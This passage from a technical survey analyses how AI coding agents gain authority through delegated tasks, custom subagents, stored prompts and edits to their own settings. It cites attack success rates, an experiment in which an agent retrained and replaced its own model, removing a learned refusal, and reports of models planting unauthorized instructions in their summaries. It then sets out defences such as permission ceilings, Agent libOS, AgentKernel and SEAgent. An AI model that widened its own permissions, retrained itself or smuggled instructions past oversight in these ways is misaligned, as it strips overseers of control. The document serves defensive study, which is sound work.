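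The tool-to-system rates apply once the malicious subagent is in place. Under automatic review, installing it succeeded in 46.2% of trials on Claude Code, so both stages would succeed about 35% of the time if they were independent. The rates also come from attacks that kept the harmful behaviour out of the subagent's instructions. When the instructions stated it openly, the attack met none of its 13 goals on Claude Code, seven on Codex and Kimi, eight on Gemini CLI, 11 on Qwen Code and all 13 on OpenCode. With review, it met one on Codex and eight on Qwen Code. The models therefore resisted some instructions at the higher level when the harmful purpose was stated.

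He and colleagues also tested features that store a prompt and return it to the agent later as a user's message. They achieved all 13 goals with scheduled tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and again with persistent goals on Codex. For Claude Code's scheduled tasks and Codex's persistent goals, the host does not show the stored prompt to the reviewing model as a user's message. They tested those two without review, so it is unclear whether the reviewing model would have refused if it saw no apparent request from the user.

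In the runs without review, the agents already had full authority over the computer, so the escalation changed only what the model was willing to do. In the runs with review, it also changed the agents' authority, because the host carried out whatever the reviewer approved. A fixed rule denying an action would apply regardless of who seemed to have requested it. However, the harmful code was in scripts, so a rule that checked command text might have missed it, and a sandbox would probably have given more protection. He and colleagues did not compare these limits.

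### Changes to settings, models and notes

Some agents have edited their own permissions. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) describes work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who showed that outside instructions could make GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, turn off user approvals in its own settings. He then found that agents on the same computer could change each other's settings. In both cases, the right to make the change belonged to the user.

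An agent can also change the model it runs on. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), the AI security company Irregular used one model for two jobs. One copy powered an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language, and another powered the coding agent that maintained the application. At first, the application got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries properly.

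The agent decided that the shared model was the cause, trained it further and replaced the original. This changed the application and all future instances of the agent. Nobody had told it to train or replace a model, and there was no outside attacker. Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to the model's weights and training tools, and less likely when the application had an obvious fix. Capable models proposed training even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they completed the whole update less reliably.

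Irregular had given the agent access to the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment, so the agent never exceeded its assigned permissions. Whether it exceeded its task is debatable, because the request specified a result but not a method. Further experiments showed effects well beyond the repair. An updated model could reproduce sensitive information from its training without access to the original source, and training by an agent removed a refusal that the model had learned. If a company relies on a trained refusal as a prohibition, an agent that can retrain the model can remove it, whereas a denial that the host enforces would remain.

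Agents can also change what they read in a later context. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that some models in training put unauthorized instructions into the summaries they used to continue long tasks. The models were allowed to write the summaries but not to use them to give new instructions.

An agent can also remove one of its own abilities. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that had no tool for deleting emails and disabled its whole email client to try to keep something confidential. It lost the use of its email without properly checking that the information was gone.

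| Case | What changed | Activation or editing? | Who had the right to make the change? | Outside attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated tasks | Text from a file became a user's request | Activation of a subagent | Only the user could make the request | Yes |
| Custom subagents | A subagent's permanent instructions | Editing | The user | Yes |
| Goals and scheduled tasks | A stored prompt became a user's request | Editing of stored tasks | The agent could store tasks, but only the user could authorize the harmful action | Yes |
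| Copilot's settings | Whether the user approves actions | Editing | The user | Yes |
| Agents on one computer | Another agent's settings | Editing | The user | Yes |
| Irregular's experiment | The model behind the application and the agent | Editing | The system's operator. The agent had access but no instruction to use it | No |
| OpenAI's training runs | Summaries for later contexts | Editing of notes | The model could write summaries but not add orders | None reported |
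| The disabled email client | The agent's access to email | Dropping an ability | The agent's owner | Not an attack on its permissions |

### What vendors have changed

Willison wrote in September 2025 that sensible agents already restricted changes to their own settings. Anthropic's protected paths and OpenClaw's read-only configuration tool fit that description, although both products still let an agent with broad enough permissions make lasting changes. Preventing an agent from editing its own files also does not stop a second agent on the same computer from editing them. Willison therefore wanted to run such agents in a locked-down container.

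Anthropic has corrected several cases in which Claude Code applied rules to the wrong place or did not apply them. Since version 2.1.246, when a session moves to an untrusted folder, Claude Code lists the permissions that the folder's settings would grant. Version 2.1.268 fixed deny rules that named a shortcut to a folder but did not cover the folder's real location. Anthropic does not present either change as a response to the attacks by He and colleagues, who report no vendor fixes. Both changes concern where rules apply, and neither would stop a delegated task from appearing to come from the user.

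Irregular recommends separate controls on whether an agent may modify a model at all and on who evaluates and approves the result. It argues that training and deployment can each be legitimate even though no one has approved combining them. This is similar to the running example, where the agent writes code under D and releases it under L.

### How often this happens

None of this evidence measures how often such problems occur in ordinary use. He and colleagues built every test around an attacker's files, allowed up to ten attempts at each goal and used the same small application throughout. Their percentages measure how often an attack works against a prepared target, not how many projects contain such files. The 13 goals also used the same entry point, so they are not 13 independent tests of an agent's defences.

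Irregular's experiment shows that an agent can replace its own model without an attacker, but few agents have access to their model's weights, training tools and a way to deploy the result. Rehberger's cases are demonstrations by a researcher who was looking for weaknesses, so they may make the problem look more common than it is. Reports of real incidents may undercount it, because an owner may never notice a saved permission or an edited settings file.

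Activation is the least documented route. Without an attacker involved, no agent in these cases switched on a component it already had in order to gain a permission. The closest evidence comes from the tests by Yang and colleagues and by Parkinson and colleagues, which did not require models to activate anything. To measure how often agents activate components unnecessarily, a vendor would have to record each activation and the task it was for.

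## How can activation be prevented from widening an agent's authority?

A host can let an agent switch its components freely and still cap what the agent can do if it checks every request against two limits that the agent cannot change. The first is a ceiling, K, which lists every operation the agent may ever perform. The second is a set of fixed denials, M, which apply whatever components are active. The agent's choice of components then determines only which of the remaining operations it can use at a given moment.

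### The formula and its proof

As before, P(A) is everything that the active components permit and D(A) everything that they deny. With the two limits, the effective permissions are:

E(A) = (P(A) ∩ K) \ (M ∪ D(A))

For every active set A, these permissions stay within K \ M:

1. Take any operation in E(A). It belongs to P(A) ∩ K, so it belongs to K.
2. It does not belong to M ∪ D(A), so it does not belong to M.
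3. It therefore belongs to K \ M. Neither step depends on which components are active, so the result holds for every A.

Suppose the company's agent never needs to release software, so K contains every operation in the running example except deploy. The company also never wants this agent to send data out, so M contains web.send. That leaves file.read, file.write and db.read.

| Active set | Effective permissions without K and M | With K and M |
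|---|---|---|
| {R} | file.read, web.send | file.read |
| {L} | deploy | none |
| {R, C} | file.read, db.read | file.read, db.read |
| {R, D, L} | file.read, file.write, web.send, deploy | file.read, file.write |
| {R, D, L, C} | file.read, file.write, deploy, db.read | file.read, file.write, db.read |

If the agent drops C while R is active, it loses db.read and no longer regains web.send. It can still gain permissions by switching, for example by activating D to get file.write, but it can never gain an operation outside K \ M.

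The proof doesn't depend on what the components contain, so it also holds if the agent rewrites them. No algorithm can determine in every case whether an agent that edits its own permissions will eventually obtain a particular one. A host with a ceiling K often doesn't need to determine this, because if deploy is outside K, the agent cannot obtain it by any sequence of edits unless it can edit K.

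The ceiling K and the fixed denials M could be combined into one limit, because K \ M is itself a smaller ceiling. Keeping them separate is useful because different people can write them and they can last for different lengths of time. A developer might write a new ceiling for each kind of job, while the company's security team writes a few fixed denials that cover every job. If the developer then includes web.send in a ceiling by mistake, a fixed denial of web.send still blocks it. AWS permissions boundaries and the Linux bounding set are also ceilings, with the exceptions described earlier.

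### From approved requests to actual effects

The formula covers the requests that a host approves, and an approved request can do more than its name suggests. If the tool behind file.read also accepts web addresses, an agent could send out a customer's details by including them in an address it reads.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, prove a version of the result that covers actual effects. They study agents that change after a user has authorized them, by learning skills or adding tools, for example. The user's grant fixes a ceiling B, and the host limits whatever permissions the changing agent proposes to those within B. For an action a in state S, the proof is a chain of subsets:

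actual effects of a in S ⊆ effects the host checked ⊆ active permissions ⊆ B

The chain depends on four assumptions:

- Every effect that matters passes through the host's check.
- An action never has effects beyond those the host checked.
- All active and delegated permissions lie within a ceiling that the user issued.
- The agent cannot alter the software that does the checking.

The file-reading tool above breaks the second assumption.

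Zhang and Zhang let an agent's active permissions shrink at any time but grow only when the agent meets conditions set in the grant, such as passing tests. If the agent can produce the evidence that it meets these conditions itself, they don't protect against a hijacked agent, and the guarantee is still B. A tighter guarantee requires at least one condition that depends on something outside the agent's control, such as an independent evaluator or a person's signature.

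A grant also lists the kinds of change to the agent that do not suspend it. If the agent changes in any other way, the host suspends the grant, even if the agent's next request is well within the ceiling. A ceiling alone does not cover the case where the permissions stay the same but the program using them is no longer the one the user evaluated.

### What a ceiling leaves open

If the ceiling K contains both db.read and web.send, and M contains neither, the agent can still leak customer records by using C and then R, because every step is within K.

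Giving each job its own ceiling helps only if the jobs do not share information. If one job allows db.read and the next allows web.send, the second could send out data that the first one read. Each effect would still lie within at least one of the user's ceilings, which is all that Zhang and Zhang's theorem guarantees. The host therefore also has to keep the first job's context and files away from the second.

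An agent can also do harm with a single permitted operation. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this on CaMeL, which has a model plan the tool calls from the user's request alone, before the agent reads any untrusted text. The owner of a smart home asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, and the agent followed its plan exactly and gave the attacker access. The task required granting access, so a ceiling on operations could not have excluded it. The ceiling would have had to specify who could receive access.

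A ceiling can also be so wide that the proof, though it still holds, guarantees very little. If the company uses one ceiling for all of the agent's work, that ceiling has to include every permission any job needs, so an agent correcting a spelling mistake may be able to deploy software.

Finally, the agent may reach the same result without passing the check. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials. It examines which of them were possible in 13 configurations of three coding agents, and who had to take part in each. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the ordinary file-editing tool, but the agent keeps broad access to the shell and can delegate to subagents that have it too. Plan mode therefore allowed the same 537 outcomes as the normal Build mode. Gemini CLI's plan mode also removes the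 shell, and allowed only 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in the default mode.

With full access, a Codex agent could bring about 599 outcomes alone. When a person or a second model had to approve risky requests, 597 outcomes were still possible, but 279 of them required the reviewer's agreement. Approval therefore limits the agent's authority only if the reviewer refuses the right requests. These figures count possible outcomes, not how often an agent would bring them about.

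### Subagents that can only narrow their permissions

An agent could get around its permission ceiling by starting a subagent with a higher one. The usual remedy is to require the subagent's permissions to be a subset of its parent's. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves by induction that, in any chain of skills, if each skill passes on only permissions it has, the last skill has no permissions that the first lacks.

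Permissions usually have several dimensions, and the rule has to cover all of them. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a grant specifies a purpose, the kinds of data the agent may handle, the operations, the destinations for the results and how many further times the agent may delegate. A child's grant must stay within its parent's on the first four and allow fewer delegations. In one example, an agent that summarizes confidential contracts may send results to the user or to internal systems. It can create a subagent that only formats the summary and returns it to the user. If the agent tries to add an outside web address to the subagent's destinations, the host refuses to issue the grant.

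Amounts such as spending must also be limited in total, because five subagents that each have their parent's spending limit could together spend five times as much. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires the combined budgets of all subagents working at the same time to fit within the parent's remaining budget. If a subagent needs more authority than its parent has, an independent authority must issue a new grant for the additional permission.

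AgentCap, Suresh and Gao's system of signed tokens, applies the same subset rule. Before each use of a delegated token, it checks every signature, limit and revocation back to the original grant, without relying on earlier checks.

The host also has to determine which of two permissions is narrower. Reading one customer's case is obviously narrower than reading every case, but "read this month's invoices" is harder to compare with "read invoices under $500". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) leaves each field of application to define how such permissions are ordered.

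The subset rule limits what a subagent can request, but the main agent can still pass it information. In an example from *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), the owner of a shipping record sets a ceiling on what all subagents can access. One subagent, assessing the risk of the shipment's recipient, requests a field above that ceiling, and the system refuses. But the main agent has an anonymized form of the field, so it can do the assessment itself and paste the result into the subagent's prompt. Narrowing permissions therefore reduces the damage a subagent can do with its own requests, but doesn't prevent it from receiving information through the main agent.

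### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a working system in which activation changes what an agent can request but not its authority over existing resources. The system is a layer of software between agents and the files, programs and services they use. Each agent or subagent runs as a process with its own capabilities. A capability grants certain rights over a particular resource, such as reading the files in one folder, and can have an expiry date or a limit on uses.

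When an agent activates a skill, Agent libOS adds the skill's instructions to the prompt and may show the model more tools, but it grants none of the rights those tools need. In the running example, activating L would show the agent a tool for deploying software. If the agent tried to use it, Agent libOS would refuse the request unless the host had separately granted a capability for deployment. The same rule applies when an agent writes a new tool, starts a subagent or connects to a newly discovered service.

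Agent libOS carries out a request only if all of these conditions hold:

- The process is still running.
- It has a capability for this operation on this resource.
- The operation is within the ceiling for the task, if the host has set one.
- A fixed policy or a person approves it.
- Enough of the process's budget remains.
- The request goes through one of Agent libOS's own operations, which identify the exact resource.

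In Agent libOS, an operation must meet every condition. A deployment fails if the process has no capability for it, even if a person has approved it, or if the task's ceiling excludes deployment, even if the process has a broad capability. An explicit denial overrides any capability that allows the operation, and Agent libOS checks again immediately before it acts, in case something has changed.

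Subagents can only receive their parent's capabilities or narrower ones. An agent also cannot recover a revoked permission by restoring an earlier state, because Agent libOS keeps only the permissions that appear in both the saved and current sets.

There are three exceptions. A process gets rights over objects it creates. When the host accepts a package that comes with files, the agent gets rights over a private copy of them. The host can also deliberately grant more rights later, unless it has set an explicit ceiling for the task. In the current format, an empty list of permitted external effects forbids them all, but leaving the field out adds no restriction, so a developer who forgets it may set a wider ceiling than they intended.

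Agent libOS also checks where information may go, which blocks some of the harmful sequences that a ceiling allows. It labels data by sensitivity, and the labels follow the data into the model's context. The host keeps a list of destinations and the most sensitive data that each may receive. A destination not on the list can receive only data of normal sensitivity. If the host labels customer records as more sensitive than that, an agent that reads them under C and then drops C still cannot send them to an unlisted address. For some listed destinations, a person can approve one exact message, and the approval works only once.

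The labels stay even if the model appears not to have used the sensitive data, so an agent that reads the database once could be blocked from sending a harmless message. Zhang chose this cautious rule, preferring one-time approvals to automatic judgments about which data influenced a message.

### How Agent libOS performed

Zhang tested the permission checks on 33 scripted tasks involving files, shell commands, skills, subagents, saved states and outside services. Each script attempted some effects that the task allowed and some that it forbade. Zhang also ran the scripts on three deliberately simple alternatives and on versions of Agent libOS that each lacked one protection.

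| Version | Safe tasks | Unauthorized effects | Allowed actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Direct tool calls | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Tool calls with a confirmation step | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Fixed categories of allowed tools | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Agent libOS without approval at the resource | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |
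| Agent libOS without separate namespaces | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| Agent libOS without narrowing for subagents | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |

The full system made no mistakes in either direction. The tasks were scripts that Zhang wrote, so the results show that the checks worked in the cases tested, not how often they would fail in use. The tests also provide little evidence of each protection's value, because only one unauthorized effect depended on narrowing subagents' permissions and none depended on approval at the resource.

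Zhang also recorded 42 runs with a real language model. Twelve were longer jobs, three each of maintaining code, using a customer website, reconciling research sources and analysing data. The model completed all twelve without a safety violation, although some of the material contained malicious instructions. On the customer website, for example, it had to ignore an injected instruction and issue exactly one partial refund.

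The other 30 runs compared two ways of showing tools to the model, with the same limits on authority in both. In half of them, the model started with a short list of tools and activated skills to reveal more. In the other half, nearly all the tools were visible from the start. All 30 runs achieved the requested result. The runs with skills used fewer prompt tokens on average, about 71,000 compared with 104,000, but needed 6.6 model calls per run instead of 3.7. A developer can therefore change which tools are shown, for convenience or cost, without changing the agent's authority. All 42 runs used one model configuration, so other models might behave differently.

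Agent libOS is an ordinary program and cannot contain everything it starts. If the host authorizes a shell or an outside program, that program can use the host's account without passing through the checks. Zhang recommends running such programs in containers or virtual machines. A malicious web page can still lead the agent to do something harmful that its permissions allow, and Agent libOS cannot control data once a trusted recipient has it. The tests did not measure how much the checks slow an agent down.

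### AgentKernel's signed grants

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose a similar layer that relies on digital signatures. An agent's permissions come from three sources. The developer declares the most that the agent may ever do, the operator who runs it allows part of that, and the system may narrow it further according to the circumstances. The agent gets only what all three allow:

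effective permissions = developer ∩ operator ∩ circumstances

A central registry signs each agent's identity card, which includes the agent's maximum permissions. When the agent creates a subagent, AgentKernel checks that the subagent's permissions are within the parent's signed maximum before it issues a new card. The new card expires no later than the parent's, and revoking the parent's card also cancels the cards of all its descendants. The agent's own code never has access to the signing key, so a hijacked agent cannot issue itself a card with broader permissions.

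AgentKernel is also designed to deal with tools that do more than they declare. Before a tool starts, a separate privileged program works out which files and network addresses the tool may use and installs that list in the operating system. The list also applies to any program that the tool starts. In the running example, a file-reading tool would fail if it tried to contact an outside address, even though the host had approved the request to read a file.

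Agent libOS leaves that kind of containment to other software, so AgentKernel has the stronger design against tools that bypass the check. But the evidence for AgentKernel is much weaker. Zou and colleagues give arguments for its security but no test results, and they leave formal verification, speed measurements and tests against attackers to later work. The containment also depends on a Linux feature that has limited availability on Windows and macOS.

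### Do policy engines fail open?

Most agent systems that limit permissions use a policy engine, which checks requests against written rules. Zou and colleagues argue that these engines "fail open" when someone makes a mistake in the rules. If a rule is too permissive, the engine grants the excess access without warning, because it has nothing else to compare the rule with. In AgentKernel, an operator who permits too much cannot give the agent permissions beyond those the developer signed.

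If the developer's signed maximum excludes deploy, the agent cannot deploy anything, even if an operator accidentally permits every operation. This is an advantage over a system with a single set of rules.

A signed grant can still be too broad. The signature proves only that the grant is genuine, so if the developer includes deploy in the maximum by mistake, every later check will confirm that deploy is within the maximum. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees assume correct permissions. They leave open who should write an agent's maximum and how anyone would check a tool's declared needs against what it does.

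The claim about policy engines is also too general. Many mistakes make a policy too strict, such as forgetting a permission in a system that denies anything not explicitly allowed. A policy engine can also combine independent limits, as AWS does, so that an excessive grant in one cannot exceed the others. The protection against mistakes comes from having several limits written by different people. Signatures add protection against tampering, which matters most when agents from different organizations work together and cannot inspect each other's settings.

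Requiring several parties to agree makes an agent less likely to be allowed a dangerous operation, but more likely to be denied one it needs. Suppose three people each write a limit, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly including a particular dangerous operation. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three include it is 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. But if each also has a 5% chance of leaving out an operation the agent needs, the chance that at least one leaves it out is about 14%. In practice, people often copy each other's settings, which makes the first figure too optimistic.

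### SEAgent's rules about information flow

SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues built against the escalation attacks described earlier, uses mandatory access control rather than a ceiling. Under mandatory access control, a system enforces central rules that its users and programs cannot relax on their own. SEAgent's rules cover both which tool the agent calls and how information reaches that tool.

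During each round of work, SEAgent draws a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another. Each tool has labels for the kind of thing it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its results are private or trustworthy. Before a tool runs, SEAgent looks for a path in the graph that matches a rule. Ji and colleagues tested four rules:

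- After an agent reads unverified content from outside, it may not use tools that write or execute, unless their sensitivity is low.
- After it reads highly sensitive personal data, it may not use the email tool.
- After it retrieves text from an unverified database, it may use only tools of low sensitivity.
- An unverified agent may use only tools of low sensitivity, whether directly or through another agent.

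The last rule addresses confused deputies. In one demonstration, an unverified web search agent asked a smart lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent had permission to open it, but SEAgent blocked the call because the request came from the search agent.

These rules can stop sequences that a ceiling allows, but SEAgent allows anything that no rule matches. In the running example, the agent reads the customer database and then uses web.send. If the agent has read nothing from outside, the first rule does not apply, and the second covers only the email tool. The four rules as written would therefore allow the agent to send the records out. With a ceiling, the host instead refuses any operation that nobody has listed.

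SEAgent can also ask the user about a matching path, and the user can permanently allow that pattern. The new exception then takes priority over the general rules. The agent cannot make this choice itself, but a user who is tired of prompts could permanently allow a path that the rules were meant to block.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the two benchmarks that Suresh and Gao also used. On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence, compared with 0.82% against IsolateGPT, which runs each tool in isolation under a separate model, and none against SEAgent. No attack on SEAgent succeeded on InjecAgent either, including added attacks that planted instructions in a database. Some of the added attacks succeeded against IsolateGPT more than half the time. Ji and colleagues designed SEAgent's rules for these kinds of attack, so the results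 do not show how well SEAgent would block a new kind.

On harmless tasks from another benchmark, API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly blocked none of those that needed one or two tools and 5.13% (only two tasks) of those that needed three or more. In both cases, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled as unverified content, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. With its memory feature on, SEAgent got 68.29% of tool calls right, compared with 72.97% for the undefended agent.

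The low rate of false alarms may not carry over to other work. Many ordinary jobs involve reading something from outside and then acting on it, such as paying an invoice that arrived by email. The first rule would block that payment if the email tool had the "unverified" label. Ji and colleagues also used no labels or rules when they tested several agents working together, so those tests measured SEAgent's memory and speed. The evidence that SEAgent stops confused deputies is limited to demonstrations.

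| | Agent libOS | AgentKernel | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Capabilities, plus a ceiling for the task | Signed permissions that can only shrink | Rules about how information reaches a tool |
| If nobody has written a rule | Refuses without a capability | Refuses | Allows |
| Harmful sequences | Limits where labelled data may go | Labels what the agent remembers | Blocks paths that match a rule |
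| Tools that do more than they declare | Needs a separate sandbox | Limits them in the operating system | Relies on correct labels |
| Attacks or forbidden effects that succeeded in tests | 0 of 119 effects | Not tested | 0% on two benchmarks |
| Harmless work refused in tests | 0 of 119 actions | Not tested | 0% to 5.13% of tasks |

### What ceilings cost

The results for Agent libOS and SEAgent suggest that a host can block forbidden actions without refusing much legitimate work if someone has written suitable limits. Both groups of researchers could see the test tasks or tools when they wrote their limits or labels, whereas a company has to write them before it knows exactly what its users will ask.

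A narrow ceiling will sometimes stop a legitimate job halfway. An agent correcting documentation may find that it also has to run a test that uses the network. Zhang and Zhang point out that the permissions an agent needs can also change because the work has moved from editing code to publishing it, even if the agent itself has not changed. If the company sets a ceiling wide enough for every stage, the agent is allowed to publish while it is still editing. If the company instead asks a person to approve each extension, that person may soon approve requests without reading them.

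A separate ceiling for each request would be the most precise solution, but nobody could keep up with writing them by hand. Models could write them instead, but they are unreliable at choosing permissions, as described earlier. Letting the agent write its own ceiling would also defeat the purpose, because a malicious page that misled the agent could then influence the ceiling too.

A ceiling for each kind of job is more practical. A company with 50 operations and 30 kinds of job would have to make 1,500 yes-or-no decisions and review them when tools or jobs change. It can spend most of that effort on a few operations. Wrongly allowing an agent to read the project's files usually does little harm, while wrongly refusing would stop most jobs, so a permissive rule is reasonable. Deploying software, sending data out and reading customer records deserve a separate decision for every kind of job.

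Limits also need attention after they are set. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information and permissions between tasks. It found more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve such material than on how to control, correct or remove it. An agent that runs for months can collect saved approvals and credentials that nobody remembers granting. A ceiling limits what the agent can do with all of them combined, but only if the company does not raise it every time a job fails.

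## How should an agent's configuration be written?

In the running example, customer records can leak because the ban on web.send belongs to C, a component that the agent can drop. In a safer configuration, components contain only permissions, and the limits go in a separate file that the host enforces and the agent cannot edit.

### The running example rewritten

This version moves web.send out of R into its own component, S, and divides the agent's work into four kinds of task. An employee picks the task when a session starts, and the agent cannot change it.

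```
COMPONENTS  (the agent switches these; the host loads only approved versions)
  R  research         allows file.read
  S  sending          allows web.send
  D  development      allows file.read, file.write
  L  release          allows deploy
  C  customer data    allows db.read

TASKS  (one per session)
  supplier research   ceiling: file.read, web.send
  code change         ceiling: file.read, file.write
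  software release    ceiling: file.read, deploy
  customer support    ceiling: file.read, web.send, db.read

FIXED DENIALS  (apply to every task)
  file.write to this file, the skills folder or startup instructions

ACTIVATION
  R, S, D   whenever the agent asks
  C         needs:  an open support case for this session
            ends:   when the case closes, or after 30 minutes
  L         needs:  passing tests for this exact version, and
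                    approval of this exact version by an employee
                    who did not write or request the change
            ends:   after one deployment, if the version changes,
                    or after 30 minutes

BEFORE THE FIRST db.read IN A SESSION
  stop any web.send that is still running
  put web.send, file.write and deploy on the session's lost list
  (the list never shrinks, and it also covers the session's subagents)

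ALLOW A REQUEST ONLY IF
  an active component allows the operation, and
  the task's ceiling includes it, and
  no fixed denial covers it, and
  it is not on the session's lost list
```

If K is the task's ceiling, M the fixed denials and H the lost list, the effective permissions are:

E(A) = (P(A) ∩ K) \ (M ∪ H)

Only P(A) depends on which components are active. Dropping a component never enlarges P(A) and may shrink it, so the agent cannot gain a permission by dropping one. It also cannot regain a lost permission, because H never shrinks during a session. The lost list is a simple form of history-based separation, and the ceiling gives the guarantee proved in the previous section.

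The customer support ceiling includes both web.send and db.read because the agent may need to check a courier's website before it opens a customer's record. The lost list makes it do so in that order:

| Step | What the agent does | Can it use web.send afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activates S and checks the courier's website | Yes |
| 2 | Activates C | Yes |
| 3 | Reads the customer's record | No. The host removes web.send before it runs db.read |
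| 4 | Drops C | No |
| 5 | Drops S and activates it again | No |
| 6 | Starts a subagent with S active | No |

The agent gives its answer to the employee, who decides what to tell the customer. If the agent needs the courier's website again after step 3, the employee has to check the site or start another session.

The fixed denials protect the agent's instruction files as well as its permission rules. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that agents load files such as AGENTS.md at startup and treat their contents as standing instructions. A skill that can write to such a file can change the agent's behaviour in later sessions, even if nobody activates the skill again. The same paper explains why the host should load only approved versions of components. A user's approval of a skill usually applies to its name, so the skill stays approved even if someone later changes its contents.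 The host can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the approved files and checking the files against it each time it loads them.

The configuration file should belong to an operating-system account that the agent's tools do not use. Otherwise, a shell command or script could edit the file without going through file.write.

### Conditions for activating a role

The standard AddActiveRole function checks little more than whether a user holds a role. C and L need stricter conditions, some of which must stay true after activation. *A Model of OASIS Role-Based Access Control* (Bacon, Moody and Yao, 2002) describes a system built around such conditions. This OASIS is an architecture for distributed services and is unrelated to XACML, which comes from a standards body also called OASIS.

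An activation rule in OASIS has the form:

x₁, x₂, …, xₙ ⊢ r

A user can activate role r if every condition on the left holds. There are three kinds of condition:

- **A prerequisite role** must already be active in the session.
- **An appointment certificate** is a credential that someone with the right role has issued. It gives no permissions by itself and only helps its holder activate a role.
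- **An environmental constraint** is a check on the context, such as the time of day or an entry in a database.

In one example, nurses cannot normally order drugs, but a doctor can issue a nurse a certificate that lets the nurse activate a pharmacy-nurse role, which permits ordering. The issuer of a certificate does not need to have the permissions it makes available. For example, a hospital receptionist can assign a patient to a doctor without being able to read the patient's records. Similarly, the employee who approves a release does not need access to the deployment system.

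Each activation rule also has a membership rule, which lists the conditions that must stay true while the role is active. If one becomes false, OASIS deactivates the role immediately. Suppose a role is available only between 16:00 and 18:00 and a user activates it at 17:23. OASIS checks the time and sets a timer for 18:00. For a condition that depends on a database, it sets a trigger that fires when someone changes the relevant entry. When OASIS deactivates a role, it also deactivates any roles that depend on it, which Bacon and colleagues call cascading deactivation.

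In this notation, the rule for L is:

release task, tests passed for version v, approval of version v ⊢ L

The membership rule should include all three conditions. If someone changes a file after approval, the software is no longer version v, so the host deactivates L before the agent can deploy the change. A company that wants two people to approve each release can require two certificates, as Bacon and colleagues suggest for businesses that need two signatures.

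The company also has to decide who can withdraw an approval. OASIS can restrict this to the person who gave it, but that person may be ill or on leave when something goes wrong. Letting anyone in the same role withdraw it is safer. OASIS can also revoke a certificate automatically at a set time, at the end of a task or at the end of a session.

Activation rules in OASIS cannot require a role to be inactive. Bacon and colleagues considered allowing this as a way to separate duties, but preferred an explicit rule about the conflicting roles. That choice suits agents well because if L required D to be inactive, dropping D would make deploy available, and the host would again have to guard both activating and dropping roles.

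An agent may also leave components active after it has finished with them. *DS RBAC* (Mühlbacher and Praher, 2009) proposed that each role should expire after a period without use. A user who needs an expired role triggers a "role fault". Depending on the settings, the system either reactivates the role and logs the event, or first asks the user to enter a password again. For an agent, that check has to be something it cannot complete itself. Expiry is safe only if components contain no denials. In the original example, C would expire while the agent was working under R, and the agent would regain web.send without doing anything.

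### How carefully people approve requests

The new configuration requires a person's approval only before a deployment. Requiring approval more often would probably protect the company less, because people approve most of an agent's requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may be harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were shown a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one in one prompt during a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also had a reason to look for weaknesses in manual approval, since it was introducing an automatic alternative.

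Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who do not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The study compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Overreaching requests that people approved when asked | Overreaching actions blocked overall |
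|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The person writes rules in advance | 66.8% | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules got the weakest protection. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was working. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach but was unlikely to do harm, so not every approval was careless. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group that wrote rules, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

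Software developers describe similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 people who use agents at work and a survey of 115. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be worse.

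When prompts become a nuisance, people also turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

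Approvers therefore need to see what an action will do. The developers in the survey by Salerno and colleagues paid attention to whether a request fitted the task and how far the access extended, and interviewees also considered whether they could undo the result. A request to deploy might show:

- **Task:** fix the rounding error in invoices, which an employee requested on Monday
- **Change:** two files, with a link to the differences
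- **Author:** agent session 118
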